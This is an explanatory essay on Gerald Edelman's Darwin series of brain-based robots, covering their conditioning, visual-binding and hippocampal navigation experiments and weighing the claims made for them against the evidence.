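The science journalist John Horgan watched Darwin IV at Rockefeller University in June 1992 and described the visit in Scientific American's *My Testy Encounter with the Late, Great Gerald Edelman*. A mainframe ran in one room, and in another a pile of machinery on wheels sat on a plywood stage littered with red and blue blocks. Nothing happened for a while, and Edelman explained that the amount of computation was "hair-raising". Then the machine rolled slowly around, nudging blocks. It left the blue ones, picked up red ones with its snout, and took them to a large box that Edelman called home.

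Horgan asked what the machine's end goal was. Edelman replied that it had only values: blue was bad and red was good. Taken literally, this would mean that the builders had assigned values to the colours, leaving the machine nothing to learn about them. According to the 1993 review, however, the machine sensed value through its snout and had to learn which appearance went with it. Edelman was probably simplifying for a visitor. Horgan saw the machine only after training, and he would have needed to compare this with its earlier behaviour to see that it had learned.

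### Darwin V and self-generated movement

A cup's image falls on a different part of the retina each time the eye moves, yet a person still sees the same cup. Some neurons in the inferotemporal cortex respond to an object in many positions. In *Behavioral constraints in the development of neuronal properties*, Almássy, Edelman and Sporns (1998) put a model of the cortex in a mobile device, Darwin V, to study how behaviour shapes the responses of neurons.

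The device's own movement could help its units respond to a pattern in any position. As the device rolls past a striped pattern, the image slides across the camera's view and excites one visual unit after another. If a unit at a later stage stays active for a moment, its connections with all of these visual units can strengthen. It will then respond to the pattern anywhere along that path. If the image jumped at random between unrelated scenes, the same rule would link unrelated units.

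A well-known animal experiment suggests that producing one's own movement matters for developing depth perception. Fox describes how, in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens that saw light only while attached to a turntable. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness and turned the table, while the other rode in a box and saw the same room moving past. The walking kittens developed normal depth perception within a few days, but the riding kittens did not.

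The equivalent test for a device would replay one machine's camera images to a second simulated brain that had no control over the wheels. If both brains developed the same responses, a smooth succession of views would be enough to produce them, without control of the movement. That result would weaken the institute's argument for real bodies, because a recording could also supply smooth views.

### Darwin VII: from taste to sight

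Darwin VII performed the block task again, and Edelman documented it more fully. The blocks were six-centimetre metal cubes, with stripes six millimetres wide or blobs two to three centimetres across. The machine carried a flashlight aligned with its camera, and when the beam reached a light sensor in a block, the block emitted a tone. According to Edelman, the striped, good-tasting blocks sounded at 3.9 kilohertz and the blobbed, bad-tasting ones at 3.3. A newspaper report by Krieger (2000) reverses the pitches and gives the machine ten times as many neurons, but Edelman's technical supplement is the better authority.

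Each of the seven subjects encountered ten good blocks and ten bad ones. At the start, the subjects picked up both kinds equally often. By the end, as a group, they responded correctly on sight more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected from choosing at random between the two responses. Fox put the training time at half an hour and Krieger at about an hour.

Edelman called this instrumental conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. The label fits in one respect, since Darwin VII had to grip a block to taste it. But the wiring looks more like classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. Food made the dogs salivate from the start, and a sound that regularly preceded the food eventually did the same. In Darwin VII, taste triggered approach or retreat through fixed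 connections, and the sight that preceded the taste came to trigger the same response.

Krichmar recalls that the group also demonstrated second-order conditioning with sights and sounds. In such an experiment, an animal first learns that one signal predicts something important, such as food or a taste. It then learns about another signal that accompanies the first, without the food or taste. For example, a dog that already salivates to a bell may begin to salivate to a light that regularly comes before the bell. Darwin VII's anatomy makes this possible because the connections from the visual and auditory areas to the value system can also change. Once stripes have accompanied the good taste often enough, the sight of them alone excites the value system. That activity can then speed up learning about a tone, much as a taste would. This is an advance on simple pairing because a learned signal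 partly takes the place of an innate one.

After the initial training, the group sometimes reversed the tastes, and Edelman reports that the machine learned the new arrangement, though he gives no figures for how long this took. The reversal shows that the link between stripes and approach was not permanent. A trained machine still grips striped blocks, so it soon learns that they now taste bad. But it backs away from blobbed blocks, and can learn that they now taste good only if it grips one by mistake or somebody puts one in its gripper. Animals that have learned to avoid something face the same difficulty.

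The builders were especially interested in how the subjects differed. In his 2002 abstract, Krichmar reported that they developed similar categorical responses while the strengths of their connections changed in highly individual patterns. Two subjects could therefore respond to stripes in the same way with different units active in the inferotemporal grid. Edelman attributed these differences to each machine's history, and wrote that an identical Darwin VII with other experiences would develop its own pattern. The seven subjects alone cannot establish this. They shared a body and an overall plan, but their random starting connections also differed. Testing the effect of history alone would require giving copies of one starting brain different series of blocks.

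These individual patterns fit Edelman's view that different brains can produce the same behaviour in different ways. But they are not evidence for his theory over others, because ordinary neural networks that start with different random connections also develop different internal solutions.

### How much of the categorization was the machine's own

Darwin VII did more than match images to stored copies. The camera's view of a block changed as the robot moved, so it rarely received the same image twice. The stripes could also appear horizontal or vertical, depending on how the robot approached the block. These orientations excite different areas of the early visual cortex, yet the robot learned to approach in both cases. No signal identified the two views as belonging together, and they had only the taste and the tone in common.

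This counts as perceptual categorization by Edelman's definition. But the blocks came in only two designs, which produced three visual patterns: horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and blobs. Darwin VII's built-in visual filters matched exactly these three patterns, so they did most of the sorting before any learning took place.

Darwin VII used 450,000 connections for this task, but so little remained to be learned that three adjustable connections would probably be enough. A program could add up the activity in each of the three filter areas, ignoring where in the image it occurs, so that the block's position would not matter. It would then need to learn only whether high totals for lines and for blobs go with good or bad tastes.

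The pigeons in Edelman's example met a higher standard by recognising fish in pictures they had never seen. A comparable test would show Darwin VII wavy lines, a grid or a ring of dots and record its first response, before it had tasted the block. Edelman's experiments used only the two basic designs, so they showed that the machine could recognise familiar patterns from new viewpoints but did not test whether it could extend a category to a new kind of pattern.

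The builders also sometimes understated how much they had supplied. Krichmar told Bioprocess Online in 2000 that the machine had a preference for light and for a specific taste, but no other experience or programming. He left out the visual filters, the reflexes and the fixed tracking connections. Press comparisons with children were more misleading. Fox credited Darwin VII with the abilities of an 18-month-old baby. Snook, the engineer who built it with Krichmar, made the same comparison when speaking to Krieger, but then suggested that a reptile's brain was a better one because the machine was "very instinctive, very reactive". Even the reptile comparison overstates the abilities of Darwin VII, which distinguished two kinds of block.

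### Whether the devices were ordinary neural networks

During the 1992 visit, Edelman told Horgan that Darwin IV was "the first nonliving thing that truly learns". It was not the first by any usual meaning of learning. In 1983, for example, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson had published a simulated controller that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, guided only by a signal when it failed. Edelman's claim is defensible only if "truly" refers to some special kind of learning, and Horgan pressed him on what that might be.

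Edelman answered that Darwin IV had values, or instincts, while other robots needed specific instructions for any task. He compared Darwin IV to a hunting dog, which builds its knowledge from a few basic instincts. Horgan objected that neural networks in general also do without specific instructions. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with training. Edelman replied that the designers of such networks had to define the input and the output. He turned for confirmation to a young colleague, Julio, who nodded after a moment's hesitation.

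The philosopher Daniel Dennett had also visited the laboratory and was not impressed. According to Scientific American, he argued in a review of one of Edelman's books that the model was a neural network whatever Edelman called it, that reentry was feedback, and that the whole was a rather crude version of old ideas.

Dennett was right about the classification. Each neuronal unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a limiting function, as units do in many ordinary neural networks. Krichmar later described the devices as robots controlled by large-scale neural networks. In 1993, Edelman argued that his models differed from others because experience selected whole populations of synapses rather than storing information in individual connections. But the published learning rule for Darwin VII adjusts connections one at a time, and ordinary networks also spread what they learn over many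 connections.

Edelman's point about inputs and outputs has more merit. Many networks of the time learned under supervision, with a trainer supplying the correct answer for every example and the program reducing the error. Darwin III's eye did not learn this way, because its value system never specified the correct movement. But the pole-balancing controller was not given correct answers either, so learning without them was not unique to Edelman's machines.

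Darwin VII's learning was closer to supervised learning than Edelman acknowledged. The builders defined its input as a camera image and its output as activity in two motor areas. Taste always excited the appropriate motor area, so it supplied the correct answer, as a trainer's label would. The robot got this answer from its own sensor after it acted, without a person preparing a list of examples. That is a practical advantage for a robot that has to work alone, but it is not a new kind of learning.

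Edelman also told Horgan that if an electronic fault scrambled a line of code in his machine, it would correct itself like a wounded organism, whereas a conventional robot would "drop dead in its tracks". Horgan noted that many programs have this resilience. Other networks of many units also often keep working after they lose a few.

The Darwin devices were distinctive in their anatomy. Krichmar contrasted them with the layered networks that were popular at the time, in which signals flow from an input layer through hidden layers to an output. The brain-based devices had separate sensory pathways, connections from higher areas back to lower ones, and excitation and inhibition within each area. This description fits the series better than it fits Darwin VII, which had no reentrant connections.

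Audiences at Krichmar's talks regularly asked why the devices needed so many neurons when small networks could produce similar behaviour. He agreed that they could, but gave two reasons for using larger ones. The first was practical, since a model that preserves the visual pathways needs a neuron for each feature at every point in the image. Edelman's group could model touch through whiskers with a network about a tenth of the size. The second was that researchers can use a large, anatomically detailed network to test theories of the brain. This is a better defence than Edelman's claim to have built the first true learner, because it presents the machines as models for studying animals. Such models have to succeed at simple tasks, but they should be judged mainly by how they compare with the animal.

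### The Segway soccer matches

At the suggestion of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, Edelman's group built its Segway soccer player for the 2005 US Open RoboCup championship in Atlanta. Each machine played alongside a human teammate. The group's player had a camera to recognise the ball, its teammate and the goals, a laser range finder and infrared sensors to detect the ball, and a device to capture and kick it. An on-board computer ran its simulated nervous system. Carnegie Mellon University entered a Segway that used conventional artificial intelligence. Edelman's team won all five games.

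Edelman attributed the result largely to what his machine had learned from experience before the games. If the teams had been equally good, the institute's team would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. The score is therefore fair evidence that the institute had the better team on the day, but weak evidence for the theory of neuronal group selection, because the winning machine was a hybrid. The score does not show how much of the win came from the simulated brain rather than from the conventional programs, the kicking device or the human players. Running both controllers on the same Segway, or playing further games with the learned connections reset to their starting strengths, would have been more informative.

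Edelman expected such hybrids to be useful in engineering. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton was less confident, telling Fox in 2005 that progress might be faster with well-defined mathematical processes that were inspired by the brain but did not copy it. Robot learning has since moved mostly in Muggleton's direction. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics in March 2025. It is built on a general model of language and images, and it learned to control robot arms from thousands of hours of recordings of people operating them. It can follow spoken requests and handle objects that were not in its training, abilities far beyond Darwin VII's. Darwin VII needed only about twenty blocks, but it had just one distinction to learn, and its designers had already built in the filters for it.

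## Cutting reentrant connections in Darwin VIII

Darwin VII had no reentrant connections, so the institute needed another machine to test that part of the theory. In *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device*, Seth, McKinstry and colleagues (2004) suggested that the brain might bind the features of an object through circuits that fire in synchrony across reentrantly connected areas of the cortex. They built Darwin VIII to test how well this would work. Because its brain was simulated, they could also remove a chosen set of connections, leave the others in place and repeat the test, which is very difficult to do in an animal.

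### Four shapes and the binding problem

Darwin VIII's world contained a red diamond, a red square, a green diamond and a green square. The machine had to learn to prefer one of them, such as the red diamond. A red diamond beside a green square excites the same kinds of unit as a green diamond beside a red square, so a machine that registered only which features were present could not tell the two scenes apart, a difficulty known as the binding problem.

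Seth and colleagues chose the competing shapes, or distracters, so that no single feature would identify the target. On one wall the red diamond hung beside a red square, so a preference for red would not help. On the opposite wall it hung beside a green diamond, so a preference for diagonal lines would not help either.

Neuroscientists had proposed two main solutions to the binding problem. In the first, regions of the parietal or frontal cortex direct attention to one place at a time, and the brain combines the features it finds there. In the second, groups of neurons that respond to the same object automatically synchronise their firing, and this shared timing marks the features as belonging together. The institute favoured synchrony. Seth and colleagues considered it a basic question how synchronised circuits could contribute to behaviour, especially when an animal has to choose one object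 among several.

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman had built a precursor in 1992. It simulated nine areas of the visual cortex with reentrant connections, along with reward and motor systems, and learned to direct simulated eye movements towards preferred objects. Reentry helped it to recognise several objects in one scene and tell them apart. But the model had no body, and its objects came from a small fixed set and stayed the same size, whereas objects in a moving robot's view change in size.

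### Training with a tone

Darwin VIII's body was a wheeled NOMAD with a camera and two microphones. It explored an enclosure with black walls, and a reflex turned it around when it reached a reflective strip on the floor.

A sound served as the training signal. As the machine approached a pair of shapes, it broke an infrared beam, and a speaker near the target emitted a tone. The designers had wired the auditory areas to the tracking area, so the machine turned towards the tone from the start. They had also wired the auditory areas to the value system. In Darwin VIII's learning rule, value activity multiplies the change in the connections from IT, the last visual stage, to the tracking area, so those connections change only while the value system is active.

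Training lasted 10,000 cycles, or 15 to 20 minutes, and included about 24 approaches to the shapes. The team regularly switched the distracters' sides so that the machine could not find the target simply by turning left or right. Early in training, the value system was inactive until the tone sounded. Later it became active as soon as the target came into view, well before the tone. Seth and colleagues compared this change with recordings from dopamine neurons in primates, which come to respond to a signal that predicts a reward.

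For the test, the team turned off the speakers and let the machine explore for 15,000 cycles. It met the same distracters as before for the first 10,000 cycles, and for the last 5,000 it met the shape that shared neither the target's colour nor its form, such as a green square when the target was a red diamond. The team trained and tested three subjects, each with its own random wiring, with each of the four shapes as the target, for 12 sessions in all.

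### From a shared phase to a turn of the wheels

Suppose the trained machine is rolling towards a red diamond on its left and a green diamond on its right. The filtered camera image contains no timing information, so the phases of the units in V2, which stand for when they fire, start out arbitrary. The sideways links between colour and line subregions join units that respond to nearly the same part of the image, so red units and diagonal units that respond to the left-hand shape draw each other towards a common phase. The green and diagonal units that respond to the right-hand shape do the same. Units also inhibit those that respond to more distant parts of the image, most strongly at their own phase, which tends to push the units for the two objects towards different phases.

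In IT, each object then produces its own pattern of activity at its own phase. IT can distinguish the red diamond from the green one, but its connections are not arranged by position, so it does not register where either shape is. The tracking area receives the positions of both shapes from V4 but has no units for colour or form. Training strengthens the connections from the red diamond's pattern in IT to the tracking area. These connections are voltage-dependent, so they can only boost tracking units that are already active. The boost comes at the red diamond's phase. The units on the left share that phase, which links the recognised object to its position, so they gain more than those on the right and the machine turns left.

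The recordings fit this account. When a red diamond and a red square were both in view, the red units in V4 split between two phases, one matching the diagonal units and the other matching the horizontal units. Activity in IT, the tracking area and the value system followed the phase of the diamond, the target. The next table gives averages over all subjects and targets.

| Area | Units responding to target | Units responding to distracter | Mean activity of target units | Mean activity of distracter units |
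|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 14.8% | 11.6% | 0.829 | 0.823 |
| IT | 4.3% | 2.9% | 0.579 | 0.467 |
| Tracking area | 19.0% | 10.8% | 0.626 | 0.398 |
| Value system | 61.3% | 10.3% | 0.537 | 0.495 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in value unit activity. The preference for the target was slight in V4 and much clearer in the tracking area, which steers the machine.

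Darwin VIII also coped with the changes in size and position that the 1992 model never faced. Its value system responded reliably to the target at apparent sizes from 8 to 27 degrees of visual angle, and up to about 20 degrees from the centre of the view. (The patent prints 120 degrees, probably a misprint for plus or minus 20, since the camera saw only about 35 degrees to either side.)

### What the researchers cut

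Seth and colleagues removed five sets of excitatory connections together. Three ran back to earlier areas: from IT to V4, from V4 to V2, and from the tracking area to V4. The other two linked colour and line subregions sideways, one within V2 and one within V4. Some devices trained with all their connections and lost these five sets just before the test. Others lacked them during both training and testing.

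Intact subjects kept the target centred in the camera's view more than 80 per cent of the time, whichever shape was the target. Both lesioned groups did significantly worse (p < 0.01). The patent shows their scores in a bar graph but does not state the percentages. Seth and colleagues concluded that reentrant connections were essential for performance above chance, but the patent does not define the chance level. It may not be 50 per cent, because a machine with no preference could point its camera between the two shapes and centre neither.

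Cutting the connections also reduced synchrony. The median correlation between the phases of different areas was 0.36 in intact subjects, 0.21 in those lesioned only for the test, and 0.17 in those lesioned throughout. In one lesioned subject, the value system alternated between two states instead of following a single object's phase.

The statistics are less precise than they look. With three subjects per target, a perfect result would occur one time in eight even if the subjects had no preference. The reported significance for each target must therefore come from counting individual approaches, which are not independent when the same subject makes them. But intact subjects succeeded with all four targets, so there is little reason to doubt that they had learned the task.

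The devices lesioned only for the test are more informative because they had trained with all their connections, so their poor scores cannot be due to a failure to learn. But connections also supply excitation, and a network may fail after a lesion simply because too little activity gets through. Seth and colleagues tried to rule this out by amplifying the output of V2 and V4 in the lesioned devices. The amount is unclear because the patent lists a scaling factor of 1.0 for both areas and the same factor for the lesioned devices. One of these figures is probably wrong, since identical factors would mean no amplification.

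With all five sets of connections cut, red units could not influence the phase of diagonal units, so colour and shape could synchronise only by accident. The effect on behaviour was harder to predict, because a lesioned device still had IT units that each combined signals from three different V4 subregions, and these might have been enough to recognise a red diamond.

Seth and colleagues called the lesioned network "feed-forward", but it still had some loops, including those within IT and within the value system. Because they made all the cuts together, the results do not show which ones caused the impairment. Edelman's definition of reentry covers both the return routes and the sideways links, but the two could have different functions. The sideways links alone might be enough to synchronise the responses to red and diagonal. Cutting only the return routes would show whether the later areas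 need to signal to the earlier ones.

Seth and colleagues wrote in their short paper that the lesions showed that both reentry and synchronisation were necessary. The evidence is stronger for reentry, because cutting the connections changed how active the units were as well as when they fired, and either change could have impaired the machine's aim. A better test of synchrony would keep the return signals at the same strength but randomise their phases.

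Learning is unlikely to make up for missing reentry in this kind of model. Seth and colleagues let the forward connections change in their three-unit demonstration network. With reentry, these connections nearly doubled in strength over 1,000 cycles. Without it, they fell to about a tenth of their starting strength, because the learning rule weakens connections between units that are out of phase.

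### Necessary for Darwin VIII

Darwin VIII needed the reentrant connections that the researchers cut, but a much simpler machine could do the same task without them. It could give each position in the image one point for red and one point for diagonal lines, then turn towards the position with the highest total. The red diamond would get two points, the red square and the green diamond one each, and the green square none. To learn a different target, the machine would only need to change which features earn points. It would bind features by their place in the image and need neither synchrony nor reentrant connections.

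Darwin VIII could not use this method because the connections that preserve position, from V4 to the tracking area, had fixed strengths. Its designers instead let experience change the connections from IT, where position is lost, so the machine needed phase to recover it. They had a biological reason for this, since the primate pathway they were modelling also becomes less specific about position at its later stages. Even so, reentry was needed because of the architecture, not the task.

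Other modellers have used timing differently. *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision* (2018) describes simulations in which Eguchi and colleagues trained a network of spiking neurons on a circle, a heart and a star. It developed three-neuron circuits joining a neuron for a simple feature, a neuron for a more complex one, and a "binding neuron" that represented the relation between them. The neurons fired in a sequence set by connection delays, not simultaneously, so the model is an alternative to binding by synchrony. It is not clearly an alternative to reentry, because the network also had feedback and sideways connections.

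The lesions also do not show that animals bind features as Darwin VIII did. The designers programmed its units to adopt the phase of their strongest inputs. To test the idea in an animal, researchers would have to disturb when neurons fire without changing how often they fire, and see whether the animal confused which colour went with which shape.

Whether binding has anything to do with experience is also a separate question. According to *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding*, a review by Feldman distinguished several binding problems that researchers often conflate. One is how the brain combines the visual features of an object, and another is why perception feels unified to the perceiver. Darwin VIII's test concerned only the first. The machine turned towards red diamonds, which a simple points system with no plausible claim to experience could also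 do. The institute did have some evidence linking synchrony to consciousness in people. In 1999, Ramesh Srinivasan and colleagues, including Edelman, reported that brain responses to an image became more synchronised across distant regions when a person consciously saw it. But their volunteers could report what they saw, which Darwin VIII had no means of doing.

### Whether reentry is only feedback

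Dennett's objection that reentry is only feedback applies to the connections that the researchers cut. Edelman answered it in the 1992 interview with John Horgan that Scientific American later published. He said that feedback runs between two wires and has a definite function: "sine wave in, amplified sine wave out."

Darwin VIII supports Edelman in one respect, because its connections from V4 to V2, unlike a thermostat, do not compare anything with a set value or correct an error. But neuroscientists commonly use "feedback" for any connection from a later visual area to an earlier one. On that broader usage Dennett was right, and he was also right that the basic idea was old. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network of reciprocally connected units that settled into stored patterns without correcting an error.

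Edelman had distinguished reentry from feedback partly by its many parallel channels. Yet the institute's own network of three units synchronised with at most one connection in each direction between any two units, so synchrony in this model does not depend on having many channels. Removing connections from the full device a few at a time would have shown how many it needed to find its target.

Cutting the reentrant connections changed Darwin VIII's tracking of its targets from good to poor. This is evidence against treating the connections as an incidental detail of the anatomy, though it doesn't settle what to call them.

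### Binding by synchrony since then

Synchrony was already controversial when the institute built Darwin VIII. The cat recordings that Edelman cited were the main evidence for it, but other recordings did not support it. Seth and colleagues cited a 2003 paper by Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner, who recorded from a motion area of the monkey brain. They used overlapping striped patterns that can look like either one moving surface or two sliding past each other. Neurons did not synchronise more when the stripes appeared to belong to one surface, although binding by synchrony predicts that they should. Researchers later found that, in natural scenes, synchrony contributed little to the information carried by neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex.

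Many neuroscientists now prefer an explanation based on firing rates. In this explanation, a first wave of activity passes quickly from early visual areas to later ones and extracts the features. Return and sideways connections then strengthen the responses to features that belong to the same object, and the higher firing rate marks them as a group. In one experiment, monkeys followed one of two curved lines with their attention. After a short delay, neurons that responded to that line fired more strongly than neurons that responded to the other. Darwin VIII's tracking units showed a similar difference, with an average activity of 0.63 for the target and 0.40 for the distracter. Reentry still has an important role in vision under this explanation, but synchrony is not needed. Some researchers still defend synchrony and argue that rhythms produced by reciprocal connections help join neurons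 into temporary groups.

More recent findings also suggest that the binding problem may be smaller than it seemed. Darwin VIII's designers put colour and line angle in separate subregions, following the view that the visual cortex handles such features in separate modules. Recordings and brain imaging have since shown that visual neurons and whole visual areas often respond to several features at once. A neuron that responds to red diagonal lines already combines colour and angle, but Darwin VIII had no such units in V2 or V4.

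## Tracing activity through the simulated hippocampus of Darwin X and XI

The researchers had cut connections in Darwin VIII's simulated brain to learn what they did. For Darwin X, they relied more on another advantage of simulation, a complete record of every unit's activity while the machine behaved. They wanted to study memory. Darwin VII had learned which blocks to grip, but Edelman conceded that its memory did not reflect sequences of events.

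In mammals, that kind of memory depends on the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain. *Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a review of transient amnesia, dates the general acceptance of its role to 1957, when William Scoville described a patient with severe amnesia. Scoville had removed the inner part of both the patient's temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. People with such damage can still remember events from early in their lives but cannot turn short-term memories into lasting memories of events.

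Rats also need the hippocampus to find their way to a remembered goal. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call these neurons place cells, and the area where a place cell fires is its place field.

### The loop that the builders copied

Signals from the rest of the cortex reach the hippocampus through the entorhinal cortex. *Noncanonical circuits, states, and computations of the hippocampus* (Farrell and Soltesz, 2025) summarises the classic description, in which these signals pass through the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, and then return to the cortex. The route from the entorhinal cortex to CA1 crosses three sets of synapses, so it is called the trisynaptic loop. A shorter route, part of a bundle of fibres called the perforant path, runs directly from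 the entorhinal cortex to CA1.

Darwin X had both routes. Suppose it is heading north towards a wide red strip on the wall. One set of filters detects the strip's colour in the camera image and sends a signal to the inferotemporal cortex. Another set detects the strip's vertical edges and sends a signal to the parietal cortex. The anterior thalamic nucleus receives the heading, which is derived from the turning of the wheels. All three areas send signals to the entorhinal cortex, and the builders tuned the connections so that each area had equal influence there. The pattern of activity in the entorhinal cortex therefore depends on what is in view, where it is in the image, and which way the machine is facing.

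From there the signals take both routes to CA1, then return through an output layer of the entorhinal cortex to the three areas they came from. CA3 units also excite one another, as do units in the dentate gyrus, so activity can circulate inside the hippocampus as well as around the large loop.

CA1 also had connections to the value system and to the motor area that helped choose a heading. These were the only connections into either area that experience could change, so anything Darwin X learned about where to go had to pass through CA1. The wiring therefore guaranteed that damage to the simulated hippocampus would impair this kind of learning, an effect that experimenters had to discover in rats.

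Farrell and Soltesz argue that the classic description has led researchers to overlook other parts of the hippocampus, such as CA2. Edelman's diagram of Darwin X also omits CA2. The machine modeled the textbook circuit, and its results apply to that circuit.

### Finding the hidden platform

Darwin X's task was a dry version of the Morris water maze. In the original, a rat swims in a tank of milky water until it finds a platform just below the surface, where it can rest. After several trials, it swims directly to the platform from any starting place, using landmarks on the surrounding walls.

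Darwin X's enclosure measured 16 by 14 feet and had a black floor and walls, with coloured paper strips of different widths on each wall. The platform was a circle of reflective black paper in the centre of one quarter of the floor. It was two feet across and covered about 1.4 per cent of the enclosure's area. The camera could not distinguish the platform from the floor, but an infrared sensor detected it when the machine reached it, and the sensor's signal excited the value system.

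Each of the nine subjects had 16 trials, four from each of four starting places. A trial ended after 1,000 seconds if the machine had not found the platform. Edelman reports that the median search time fell from 532.1 seconds in the first four trials to 223.5 seconds in the last four (p < 0.01). After 8 to 10 trials, the machine generally went straight to the platform from any start.

Darwin X took 223.5 seconds, a long time for a direct route across a room, but it drove for only about eight seconds at a time. It then stopped to compare three headings, waiting three seconds at each. If the 223.5 seconds included these pauses, the robot could have chosen a heading no more than 13 times.

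Searches could have become shorter merely because the subjects learned to avoid the walls, since coming too close to one weakened connections that had just been active. To test whether the subjects remembered where the platform was, the group therefore removed it and let trained subjects search for it. The subjects concentrated on the area where it had been, as trained rats do, which learning to avoid walls would not explain. Edelman gives no figure for how much time they spent there.

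A robot can also find a goal from several directions without a map of the room. *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI* (Chen, Hwu and colleagues, 2020) describes a wheeled robot modelled on insects that found its way back to a goal by recognising landmarks and keeping a running total of its own movements. It did not represent where objects in the room were relative to one another. The researchers therefore had to look inside the simulation to find out how Darwin X solved the task.

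In *Characterizing functional hippocampal pathways in a brain-based device*, Krichmar, Nitz and colleagues (2005) found CA1 units that were active only in particular parts of the enclosure, and compared them with the place cells of rodents. Nobody had assigned a place to any unit. Each CA1 unit started with random connections, so it received its own mixture of signals about colours, edges and headings. Near one corner, for example, a red strip might look wide while a blue one was out of view, and a unit whose connections happened to suit that combination would respond there. Learning could then strengthen the connections that had been active.

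### Tracing a response back to its sources

In Darwin X, the researchers could find out exactly which signals had made a particular unit respond at a particular moment, which they could not do for the already well-known place cells in rats. In a method they called a backtrace, they chose a reference unit in CA1, listed the units that had sent it signals just before it responded, did the same for each of those units, and continued backwards through the recording.

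In a small invented example, R is a CA1 unit that sends signals to the motor area and responds strongly as the machine passes the red strip. Three units connect to R. In the previous cycle, A, in CA3, had an activity of 0.8 and a connection strength of 0.5, so it contributed 0.40. C, in the entorhinal cortex, had an activity of 0.5 and a strength of 0.3, so it contributed 0.15. B, also in CA3, has the strongest connection, at 0.8, but it was inactive and contributed nothing. The backtrace therefore keeps A and C, drops B, and then looks for the units that had excited A and C.

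| Cycles before R responds | Active unit | Area | Source of its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | CA3 | D |
| 1 | C | Entorhinal cortex | F |
| 2 | D | Dentate gyrus | E |
| 2 | F | Inferotemporal cortex | Camera image |
| 3 | E | Entorhinal cortex | G |
| 4 | G | Anterior thalamic nucleus | Turning of the wheels |

R responded to a signal about colour, which took the short route through F and C, and a signal about heading, which took the trisynaptic route through G, E, D and A. B would have seemed most important in a wiring diagram, which shows how strong each connection is but not whether it carried a signal on this occasion.

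According to Chen and colleagues, Krichmar's group identified different functional pathways through the simulated hippocampus and observed how they influenced place activity and behaviour. In rats, Vegard Brun and colleagues reported in 2002 that CA1 neurons still had place fields after losing their input from CA3, so the perforant path can maintain place fields on its own. A backtrace of Darwin X can also show how much of the signal behind a single response came by each route.

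A backtrace is limited because it identifies every unit that contributed to a response, including those the response did not need. If A's signal alone would have made R respond, the backtrace still includes C when C also contributed.

### Different routes to the same response

Suppose the invented machine passes the red strip again on a later trial. This time A is silent and B has an activity of 0.5. B contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, the same as A did before, so R responds just as strongly. Edelman used the term degeneracy for this ability of different structures or circuits to produce the same output, much as a traveller can reach the same town by train or by bicycle. It differs from redundancy, in which a system keeps identical spare copies, such as a car's two matching headlamps.

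Backtraces of Darwin X revealed a very large number of possible routes to the response of a single unit. The number alone is not surprising, because if every unit had ten active senders, a backtrace of only four steps could find 10,000 routes, whatever theory had inspired the network. Comparing trials gives better evidence. Krichmar and Hwu (2022) report in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* that when the robot passed through the same spot on the same heading, a place unit responded similarly each time, but the activity that led to its response differed dramatically.

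Krichmar and Hwu also describe degeneracy in behaviour. The nine subjects, which differed in their random connections, reached the platform in different ways. Some bounced off the red wall, some off the blue wall, and others headed straight for the platform. Some subjects also learned better than others.

The most direct evidence came from disabling senses, because the researchers changed the system and observed what happened, whereas a backtrace only reconstructs past activity. The machine had a camera, whiskers, a compass and a laser range finder, and its behaviour and place activity remained stable when the researchers disabled one or more of them. Krichmar and Hwu use the name Darwin X for both devices, but the one with whiskers and a range finder was Darwin XI. Its builders had, however, given it several senses that carried overlapping information about its position. The experiment shows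 that the simulated nervous system could use this overlap, whereas a program that steered by the camera alone would have failed when the camera was disabled.

Edelman suggested that degeneracy might also be common in the neural networks of living animals. Darwin X makes this plausible, since its connections followed rodent anatomy. But many networks in which many units feed into one will show degeneracy, so finding it in Darwin X does not favour his theory over others.

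### Granger causality and causal cores

The institute used a method from economics to distinguish signals that had an effect from those that only arrived. In 1969, Clive Granger proposed that one series of measurements can be called a cause of another if its past helps to predict the other's future. The method is now common in neuroscience. *Neural activity patterns in the chemosensory network encoding vomeronasal and olfactory information*, a study of smell in mice, calls it the most widely used tool for finding causal relationships between such series.

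In the simplest version, a researcher first predicts R's activity from R's own past. Suppose the predictions have an average squared error of 0.010. The researcher then adds A's past activity, and the error falls to 0.006. If the improvement is too large to be due to chance, A "Granger-causes" R. If adding C's past activity instead reduces the error only to 0.0099, C probably does not Granger-cause R.

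The name "Granger causality" can mislead, because prediction is not the same as causation. If one entorhinal unit excites C quickly and R a little later, C's activity will predict R's even if C has no effect on R. Researchers correct for this by including the entorhinal unit's past activity in the prediction. If C's past then adds nothing, the apparent influence disappears. Researchers studying an animal may not have recorded the unit responsible, but in Darwin X they had recorded every unit.

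In *Spatial navigation and causal analysis in a brain-based device*, Krichmar, Seth and colleagues (2005) applied the method to interactions within and between the simulated hippocampus and cortex. They identified different functional pathways, which shifted as the machine learned the task. From these results, they predicted how the perforant path, the trisynaptic loop and the exchange between hippocampus and cortex affect place cells and navigation.

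Seth and Edelman (2007), in *Distinguishing causal interactions in neural populations*, extended the analysis to single responses. They started with the large set of interactions that could have led to a chosen unit's activity, then used Granger's test to find those that were causally significant for it, which they called the causal core. In the invented network, the full set would contain both routes to R, while the core might contain only the one through A. Seth and Edelman found that the cores in Darwin X were small compared with the full sets and shrank as the machine learned.

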